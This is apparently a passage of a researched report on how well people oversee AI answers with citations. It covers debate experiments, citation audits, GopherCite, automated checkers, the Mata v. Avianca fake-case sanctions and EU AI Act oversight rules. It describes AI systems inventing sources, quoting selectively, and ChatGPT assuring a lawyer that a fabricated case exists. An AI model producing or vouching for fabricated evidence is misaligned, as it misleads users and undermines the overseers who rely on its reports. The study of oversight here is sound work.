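In the second study, participants did check the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, each of whom researched 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. For each question, they stated how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

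Guided research didn't improve their verdicts. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. In the first of two waves, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. In the second, where participants got a $15 bonus for each right answer, the two groups did about equally well. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI help also averaged 73%. The best two beat all 106 freelancers, although the worst two did very badly.

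One question was how to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban. The two options were identical except that one used *klaku* and the other *krixa*. The list GPT-4 gave the freelancers sensibly began with looking up those two words. But it also included checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which was in both options and so couldn't help anyone choose between them. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

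Such details may also explain the study's most worrying result, which is that freelancers in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they confirmed any part of GPT-4's reasoning, whether or not that part supported the conclusion. Someone who checked the funeral phrase would have found that GPT-4 was right about it, and might then have trusted its choice of verb more.

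The list made people more cautious only when GPT-4 was right. In those cases, people with the list moved less towards GPT-4's answer than people without the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer equally.

The researchers paid $17.50 a question, or about $89,000 before bonuses, for roughly 5,000 verdicts that were slightly less accurate than GPT-4's own answers. It was not enough to assign people to check, give them time and pay them fairly well when they lacked the background to recognise what mattered.

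### Two advocates and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides which answer is right. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

In some versions, the advocates have a document that the judge can't see. They can quote from it, and software confirms that each quotation is genuine. This would stop an advocate from altering a quotation as Perplexity altered Sharon Graham's, but not from quoting selectively. The opponent can help with that by quoting what was left out. In the earlier police report example, an advocate for the wrong name could truthfully quote page 2, but the other advocate would have good reason to quote the correction on page 30.

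*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies of debate had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate on difficult reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with a debate than with a single advocate. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

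Those successes may not carry over to someone checking a cited answer, because she can usually open the source herself. Carro and colleagues note that, in work published in 2024, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge had all the information the debaters had.

Their own experiments used no hidden text. The judges had no expertise in the topics, which were little-known scientific and technical developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One debate was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only funded early research. Someone who wrongly believed that such aircraft had never existed would tend to choose the second statement.

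Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debates therefore seem to have corrected some false beliefs. But only 92 judges took part in them, with 38 answering correctly before and 53 after, and with so few people, 57.6% can't be reliably distinguished from the 50% expected from guessing. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%, but it takes several people's time.

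*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate in judging claims about COVID-19. People reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with a single AI advocate, whether they accepted the scientific consensus or were sceptical of it. When a single advocate argued against the existing beliefs of people who accepted the consensus, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

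A single advocate is a weak comparison, however, if the researchers make it defend the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always accepted its answer would be right only half the time. A real AI system normally gives the answer it considers best, so a judge who always accepted it would be right as often as the AI. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten this simpler arrangement with a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' experiments don't provide such a test, because their single advocate also had to defend an assigned answer.

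Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative styles of argument moved judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

### What the measures cost and change

The measures differ in how much work they give the overseer and in whether they affect wrong answers more than right ones.

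| Measure | Extra work for the overseer | Effect when the AI is wrong | Effect when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing step (Buçinca and colleagues) | A decision, a wait or a click each time | Fewer wrong suggestions followed | Possibly more right answers lost |
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Almost none | Slightly more agreement | Slightly more agreement |
| Diagram with scores (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Reading the diagram, but fewer links opened | No detectable change | No detectable change |
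| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Reading two arguments | More accurate | No detectable change |
| Guided research (Recchia and colleagues) | Reading the list, on top of 20 minutes' research | No detectable change | Less confidence in the right answer |

Debate doesn't fit this table, because the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment had no AI answer to accept or reject. Each debate was up to 600 words long and took two to three minutes to read.

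As with links and explanations, how much a measure helps depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that the AI is right on a share *a* of questions, and that a measure gains *w* right answers per 100 questions when the AI is wrong and loses *r* per 100 when it is right. The measure reduces the total number of mistakes only if

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *r*

For the forcing steps, *w* was 19 and *r* was about 5, so they help only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The AI in Buçinca and colleagues' study was right 75% of the time, just below that threshold, which is why the gain was so small. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same steps would prevent about 10 mistakes per 1,000 questions and cause about 48. They would be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about five times as much harm as losing a right one. The threshold is uncertain because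 the estimate of *r* is uncertain. But any measure that loses some right answers will eventually do more harm than good as the AI improves.

Arguments for both answers don't appear to have that problem, but overseers still have to read more of them to prevent each mistake as the AI's errors become rarer. If the arguments prevent 16 mistakes per 100 wrong answers, and the AI is wrong 2% of the time, an overseer has to read about 310 pairs to prevent one mistake. At a minute per pair, that takes just over five hours. Spending that long could be reasonable for drug doses, but for most other claims the overseer would need a way to choose which answers to examine, and the uncertainty marks tested so far haven't provided one.

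## Audits of whether the evidence shown supports the claim

An overseer can catch an error only if the evidence reveals it, no matter how she chooses which claims to check. Auditors compare AI answers with the sources those answers cite to estimate how often the evidence could reveal an error.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

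| Statement | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1912. | A | A gives 1912 | Yes |
| It closed in 2019 and reopened in 2021. | B, C | B gives the closure, C the reopening | Yes, together |
| It holds 40,000 books. | D | D gives 14,000 | No |
| Entry is free. | None | – | No |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Page A supports its statement, and page D doesn't. Pages B and C each support half of a shared statement, and both count because together they support all of it. Three of the four pages therefore count, so precision is 75%.

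If precision is low, a reader who opens a source often finds that it contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it. If recall is low, many claims have no cited source that supports them. An assistant could raise its recall by citing every page on the web after each sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. Entry to the library may well be free, for example, even if the cited source doesn't say so.

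These definitions come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), the founding audit in this field. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search assistants, and 34 trained raters judged the answers. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Average recall was low partly because YouChat rarely cited anything and scored 11.1%, while the other three averaged 65%.

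Raters gave the answers an average usefulness score of 4.50 out of 5 before examining the citations. The assistants with the least precise citations got the highest scores. Bing Chat had a citation precision of 89.5% and a usefulness score of 4.34, while YouChat had 63.6% and 4.62. Liu and colleagues think this is because some assistants copied closely from their sources. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied lines about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

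The correlation of −0.96 comes from the averages of only four assistants, whose usefulness scores differed by less than 0.3 points, so it isn't decisive. It also doesn't show that any one assistant's more useful answers had worse citations. The high usefulness scores for all four assistants are more informative, because the people who gave them hadn't yet looked at the evidence, and most readers never do.

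### What experts found when they looked

In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), 21 people with research-level expertise asked an assistant about their own fields and about debated topics. All 21 complained of citations that didn't support the statement or misrepresented the source. Eighteen complained of missing citations, and 12 noticed that several citations led to the same content. One expert said a statement was true but couldn't tell where the assistant had got it.

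The researchers then used software to audit three assistants on 303 questions. About two-thirds of the citations from You.com and Bing Chat supported their statements, and fewer than half of Perplexity's did. Even when one of the listed pages supported a statement, the assistants often cited a different one. A reader who clicked that citation would have found no support for the statement and might have rejected it, though she could have confirmed it on another listed page.

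### Audits from 2025 and 2026

AI research assistants now search for minutes and then write long reports with many citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them in August 2025 and found that roughly 40% to 80% of citations were accurate. GPT-5's research mode did best, at 79%. Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, yet the audit found that 97.5% of their relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The ranking of products is therefore less reliable than the general finding that many citations are inaccurate.

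In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models current in spring 2026. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who checks only that a source exists and is relevant will therefore miss most of the failures.

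Support also fell as the models searched more. With a limit of two searches or other tool uses, the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures were 17% and 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In one system, AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final report introduced 85% of the errors in it. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims its notes didn't support, and the rest were faulty citations for claims the notes did support. Agents that summarised a single document made far fewer mistakes than most other agents.

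It is hard to say whether citations have improved since 2023, because the tests differ so much. The library answer had a precision of 75% by Liu and colleagues' definition. Onweller and colleagues score each citation separately, so B and C would probably fail and the answer would get 25%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also uses a measure called citation precision, but requires only that the source support some key points of the statement. By that test even D would probably pass, and the answer would get 100%. This may help explain the accuracy of 78% to 94% on a benchmark cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

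Comparisons that give successive models the same test show little sign of steady progress. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 (48% versus 59%) and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 (54% versus 77%), although Claude Sonnet improved from 52% to 59%.

Google's AI Overviews became more accurate but harder to verify between October 2025 and February 2026. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, tested them on about 4,300 short factual questions. According to The New York Times, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that contained something their sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

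Google objected that the test questions contain mistakes and don't resemble real searches. Oumi compared each overview only with the lines its links pointed to, so it would have counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page.

By these figures, an unsupported claim is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Of 1,000 overviews in February, 910 would be correct, and about 510 of those would contain something unsupported. Even if all 90 wrong ones did too, only 15% of the overviews with unsupported content would be wrong, so a reader who rejected them all would reject far more right answers than wrong ones. Oumi judged accuracy only on the question asked, so the unsupported part of a correct overview may be a side detail.

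### Five ways evidence can fail

A source passage beside the claim exposes some failures, but for others the reader has to leave the answer.

| Failure | Can a passage beside the claim reveal it? | What else the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | No, because the AI can invent the passage too | Open the link or look up the title |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Often, if software copied the passage unchanged | Search the rest of the source if the passage doesn't settle it |
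| Accurate quotation out of context | Rarely | Read the text around it |
| One-sided selection | No | Read the whole source and look for others |
| Unreliable source | Only if the site's name or the wording gives it away | Find a second, unrelated source |

Assistants that can search the web still invent some sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited were made up. Models that cite from memory do much worse, and invented court cases are a well-known example. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) collected 17,443 references from four models without search, some of which were already old models. Under the most favourable instructions, software could confirm that 47.5% of the best model's references existed. When the researchers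 asked for recent publications only, the confirmed share for that model fell from a baseline of 38% to 12%. Nearly all its references still carried a date in the requested range, so they looked right.

A passage can also mislead even when it is quoted word for word. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of the extracts in one system and 6.4% in another lacked necessary context. These rates are low, and readers could often notice the problem by reading the neighbouring sentences.

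One-sided selection is harder to notice. Nineteen of the 21 experts complained that assistants picked out convenient parts of a source, and one found that a cited page "actually has both pros and cons" although the answer gave only one side. In the 2025 audit, between 55% and 95% of the research assistants' answers to debate questions did not include arguments on both sides. For some questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, a one-sided answer was partly what the user had asked for.

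The experts also clicked on fewer citations when their questions matched their own views, averaging 0.48 compared with 1.72 when the questions went against their views. They were thinking aloud on a video call, which probably raised both figures, but the difference suggests that people are least likely to look for missing evidence when they already agree with an answer.

A source's reputation is a poor indicator of whether it supports the claim. Ouyang and Narechania scored 1,517 references from nine assistants. Qwen's references were among the best for authority (3.22 out of 4) but the worst for relevance (2.03). A doubtful source is also only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Google's AI Overviews cited Facebook in 7% of their wrong answers and 5% of their correct ones.

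### Supported by a quotation and still false

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs each answer with a quotation. Software restricted the quotations to exact text from the pages the model had retrieved. On ordinary factual questions, human raters judged 80% of its answers to be both plausible and supported by the quotation.

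The researchers then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters judged both answers plausible and supported.

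Raters judged 59.3% of the answers to be plausible and supported. Other raters, who saw a list of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations, judged only 22.4% of the same answers to be true. Even if every true answer was also supported, 36.9% of the answers were supported but false. The questions were chosen to provoke false answers, so the rate would be much lower in ordinary use.

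In the Red Bull case, a reader might see from the word "slogan" that the quotation isn't meant literally. Menick and colleagues point out a deeper problem. A model that must quote something can only give answers that somebody has written down. Few people have written that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so there is little to quote to support the true answer. GopherCite did answer correctly when asked how much of the brain people use, because it could quote an article debunking the myth that they use only 10%. Requiring evidence can therefore push a model towards a false claim that many pages repeat.

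### Leaving the comparison to software

Perhaps another AI model could do this work instead of people, by reading each source and reporting whether it supports the claim. The case for this is strong when reports are long. In the 2025 audit, GPT-5's research mode averaged 142 statements per report and 1.4 citations per statement, or about 200 citations per report. About 41 of those would be inaccurate. A person who spent a minute on each citation would need more than three hours to check all 200.

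Checking whether a reference exists is the easiest check to automate, because software can look the reference up in a catalogue. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of their program's verdicts by hand. They confirmed 31 of the 32 "real" verdicts and 29 of the 33 "invented" ones. The program had left the other 35 references unresolved. The researchers found that 16 of these were invented and 4 were real, but they couldn't settle the remaining 15.

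Judging whether evidence supports a claim is harder. Hirsch and colleagues' checker gave the same verdict as people on 38 of 50 sentences (76%). Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people judging the same sentences independently reached only 0.71, so the sentences themselves account for some of the disagreement. The task was also harder than a yes-or-no judgment because the verdicts distinguished several types of error. In Venkit and colleagues' 2025 audit, the checker's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.62. Most of the recent audits rely on such checkers, so their figures include the checkers' mistakes.

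An imperfect checker can still save a lot of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 claims lack support, and a checker flags 80 of those along with 90 of the 900 supported claims. An overseer who reads the 170 flagged claims can find 80 of the 100 unsupported ones. If she read 170 claims at random, she would find about 17.

She may stop looking at the other 830 claims, 20 of which lack support. Skitka's students often missed events their aid failed to flag. A checker that marks only suspicious claims could have the same effect, and marking the rest as "verified" might strengthen it.

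A checker that reads only the cited source also can't detect errors in that source. It would probably have passed "wings", and it would have passed the claim that Thomas Germain won a made-up hot-dog-eating championship. It can't detect what the answer left out, either. Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool shows contradicting excerpts, but only from the answer's own sources and the works those cite. Software could search more widely, but someone would then have to decide which of the conflicting sources to believe.

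That decision is the main work left for a person, and it requires knowledge of the subject more than patience. She also has to decide whether missing evidence would change the conclusion, and keep testing the checker on claims it didn't flag. In the invented example, if she read 50 randomly chosen claims from the 830 unflagged ones, she would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one that lacked support.

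## Unchecked citations at work and the legal duty to oversee

Some jobs, such as practicing law, require people to check sources. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court vouches for the legal claims in it, and the other side has good reason to look for mistakes. Court records therefore show in unusual detail what happens when nobody properly checks an AI's citations, and who finds the errors.

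### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed the rest of the events from testimony and the chat history.

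Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, then to provide case law, then to "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced names, references and excerpts for cases that didn't exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, which publishes federal appeals court decisions. Schwartz couldn't practise in the court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had checked the filing's style and grammar but read none of the cases.

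Anyone could have checked the citations, because a volume and page number identify one place and free websites show the decision printed there. Schwartz knew this. He looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, although it is unclear from his testimony whether he did so before the first filing or only before a later one. The failed search should have alarmed him, but he didn't act on it. He supposed that the case might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. He had confirmed that two of ChatGPT's other cases existed, which may have reassured him.

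Avianca's lawyers exposed the problem within two weeks. In their reply of 15 March, they listed seven decisions they couldn't find and said the few cases they had found didn't support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it, and Schwartz read it but withdrew nothing. The court couldn't find several of the cases either and ordered copies in April. Mata's lawyers handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt starts with the death of a man called George, then turns to the complaint of another man, Anish, whose flight was overbooked. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that *Varghese* wasn't a real decision.

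At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and got the reply that it "does indeed exist". He gave the court conflicting accounts of why he had asked.

In June Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the first filing without any inquiry, but much of the opinion concerns what the lawyers did after Avianca challenged them. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

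### A count without a rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, analysed the American entries in October and counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the time of the analysis.

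*AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. AI search usually shows its sources. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

We can't use these cases to estimate how often AI citations are wrong or how often lawyers fail to check them. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover all fake citations in court filings. It includes a case only if someone notices the problem, a judge addresses it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. If half of all filings with invented material meet those conditions, there have been about 4,700 such filings, and if one in fifty do, there have been about 117,000. Neither number would give a rate,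 because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI.

The database doesn't include successful checks. If a lawyer looked for *Varghese*, couldn't find it and deleted the citation, the database would have no record of it. It therefore can't be used to compare lawyers who check with lawyers who don't.

The trend is also uncertain. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't think there are that many cases overall. But the counts for recent months are probably incomplete. Charlotin's database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. At most 117 of those date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 date from earlier quarters, and more such cases may be added.

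To estimate a rate, researchers have to examine a defined set of documents, including those nobody has complained about. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites one such analysis, in which Sakai and colleagues found invented references in about 300 of 17,000 papers (1.8%) from three leading language technology conferences. A similar search of randomly chosen court filings would give a better estimate of how common the problem is than the database can.

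### A report for the Australian government

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that cost about A$440,000. It reviewed the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report credited a law professor with a book that didn't exist. He found about 20 errors. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge.

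In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed. If the recommendations didn't depend on the missing sources, those sources mainly made the report look better researched than it was.

Rudge became suspicious without needing a link, because he knew the professor's field and could see that the title didn't fit it. Deloitte and the department both had reason to check the references before publication, but an outside reader found the errors first. In June 2026, Hale described AI hallucinations in a report by KPMG, another large consultancy (*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*).

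### Peer reviewers and their selective checks

Readers may assume that peer reviewers, who judge academic papers before publication, check the references. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more, all of whom had published at one of two large computing conferences. Reviewers considered citations important, but few said they verified almost all citations to work they didn't know. They concentrated on the citations that mattered most to a paper's argument, such as the source of its method, and paid less attention to background references.

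The most common obstacle was lack of time, which 178 of the 203 mentioned. Finding the exact statement in the cited source was a problem for 128, and 72 asked for a tool that would find it for them. Lack of expertise was another obstacle. One interviewee said that if you don't know a field well, "90% of the citations can't be verified".

It was also unclear who was responsible for checking citations. One reviewer called it "primarily the author's responsibility". Of the 188 people who consulted their conference's guidelines, 95 said the guidelines didn't mention verifying citations, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Fang and colleagues conclude that responsibility is fragmented among authors, reviewers and the wider research community. Authors and reviewers may therefore each rely on the other to catch a bad citation.

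Clearer guidance might help, since reviewers who were more aware of guidelines reported checking more. But this link may exist because conscientious reviewers both read guidelines closely and check more citations. The study also relies on self-reports, and only about 3.5% of the people invited completed its 49-question survey on citations. Those who did probably care about citations more than most, so the typical reviewer may check even less.

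### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The text published by activeMind.legal says that overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and to override the output or stop the system.

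A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. Mata's filing also passed through two lawyers, but it didn't get a separate second check because LoDuca relied on Schwartz's work.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, moving the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The starting date for high-risk AI built into products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

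Even then, the duty to oversee will not cover many of the AI answers with citations that people read. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a chatbot that helps a lawyer argue for a client or a consultant write a report.

For the systems it does cover, Article 14 mostly concerns what an overseer is able to do. Even with a well-designed screen that shows every source passage, an overseer could still approve each output without reading it. Knowing about automation bias isn't enough to prevent it either. In one of Skitka's experiments, students who had learned about such errors still followed more than 40% of the aid's wrong recommendations.

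*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out how hard it is to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. A more practical test might be to insert known errors into a system's output and count how many the overseers catch. This would measure their decisions, whereas a training certificate or questionnaire shows only that someone has told them about the bias.

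### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws like this can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies ask. Requiring oversight then makes a flawed system look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who reviews the system's output. When the system causes harm, that person gets the blame instead of the agency that chose it and the company that built it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

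Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments on checking support much of this argument, since even people told to verify advice often followed it when it was wrong. But links helped readers of medical notes catch most of a summary's errors, so oversight can work. Its success seems to depend on the task, the display and the person's knowledge, which is a good reason to demand evidence about each arrangement, as Green proposes.

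Besides requiring human oversight under Article 14, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their suppliers to manage risks, so a company can't lawfully rely on the overseer alone. Green's objection would apply most strongly if regulators enforced those duties weakly and accepted a named overseer as proof that a system was safe.

### A trail for other people to follow

One argument for visible sources is that people other than the first reader might use them. Schwartz and LoDuca failed to verify the cases they cited, but because their filing gave exact references, Avianca's lawyers could show that the cases didn't exist. If the filing had said only that courts generally accept the argument, disproving it would have been much harder. A precise citation lets opponents, auditors and courts find out what went wrong and who could have prevented it.

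*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another example, *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants could check those descriptions too, and they wrote to the court again.

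This works best when someone has a motive to check, as an opponent in a lawsuit does. Readers of a published document may each leave the checking to someone else. Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotic drugs. Other authors cited it to suggest that opioids weren't addictive in general. In 2017 Leung and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. They could trace the error through the citations, but by then it had been spreading for 37 years.

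Unchecked citations also shift work onto other people. Castel noted that opponents waste time and money exposing fake cases, and a New York judge made the same complaint in January, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Visible sources can strengthen Green's objection, because a company whose system gives a false answer can say that the user had the links and should have checked them. Google has argued much the same about its search summaries.

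A trail mainly helps people hold someone accountable after an error. To prevent the next error, it has to change what somebody does before filing or publishing, and penalties are one way to do that. Suppose looking up a case takes two minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $10, and one AI citation in 100 is invented. If the lookup always exposes a fake, it saves money when filing one would cost the lawyer more than $1,000 on average. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the American lawyer entries that had a dollar figure. If courts imposed that amount for at least one invented citation in three, the money alone would justify the lookup. But only 158 of the 587 entries had a dollar figure, and an undiscovered fake costs the lawyer nothing. Reputational damage may be a stronger incentive.

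Schwartz testified that he believed ChatGPT couldn't invent a case. If he did, he saw no chance of an error, so no penalty, however large, would have made him check. Publicity about *Mata* may therefore have prevented more mistakes than the fine did, by teaching other lawyers that the risk exists. The later rise in similar cases doesn't disprove this, because far more lawyers now use AI.

Courts can also require lawyers to vouch explicitly for their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one set of court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. This makes the duty harder to overlook, but LoDuca had already declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true. A signature makes it easier to hold the signer responsible, but it doesn't show that the signer checked the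 citations.

An automatic lookup would do more to stop invented cases before they reach a judge. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the nonprofit Free Law Project. If courts ran such a lookup on every filing, it would flag *Varghese* within seconds, whether or not the lawyer had checked. It wouldn't catch false descriptions of cases, like those in the *Leiske* brief. Someone still has to compare those descriptions with the decisions.
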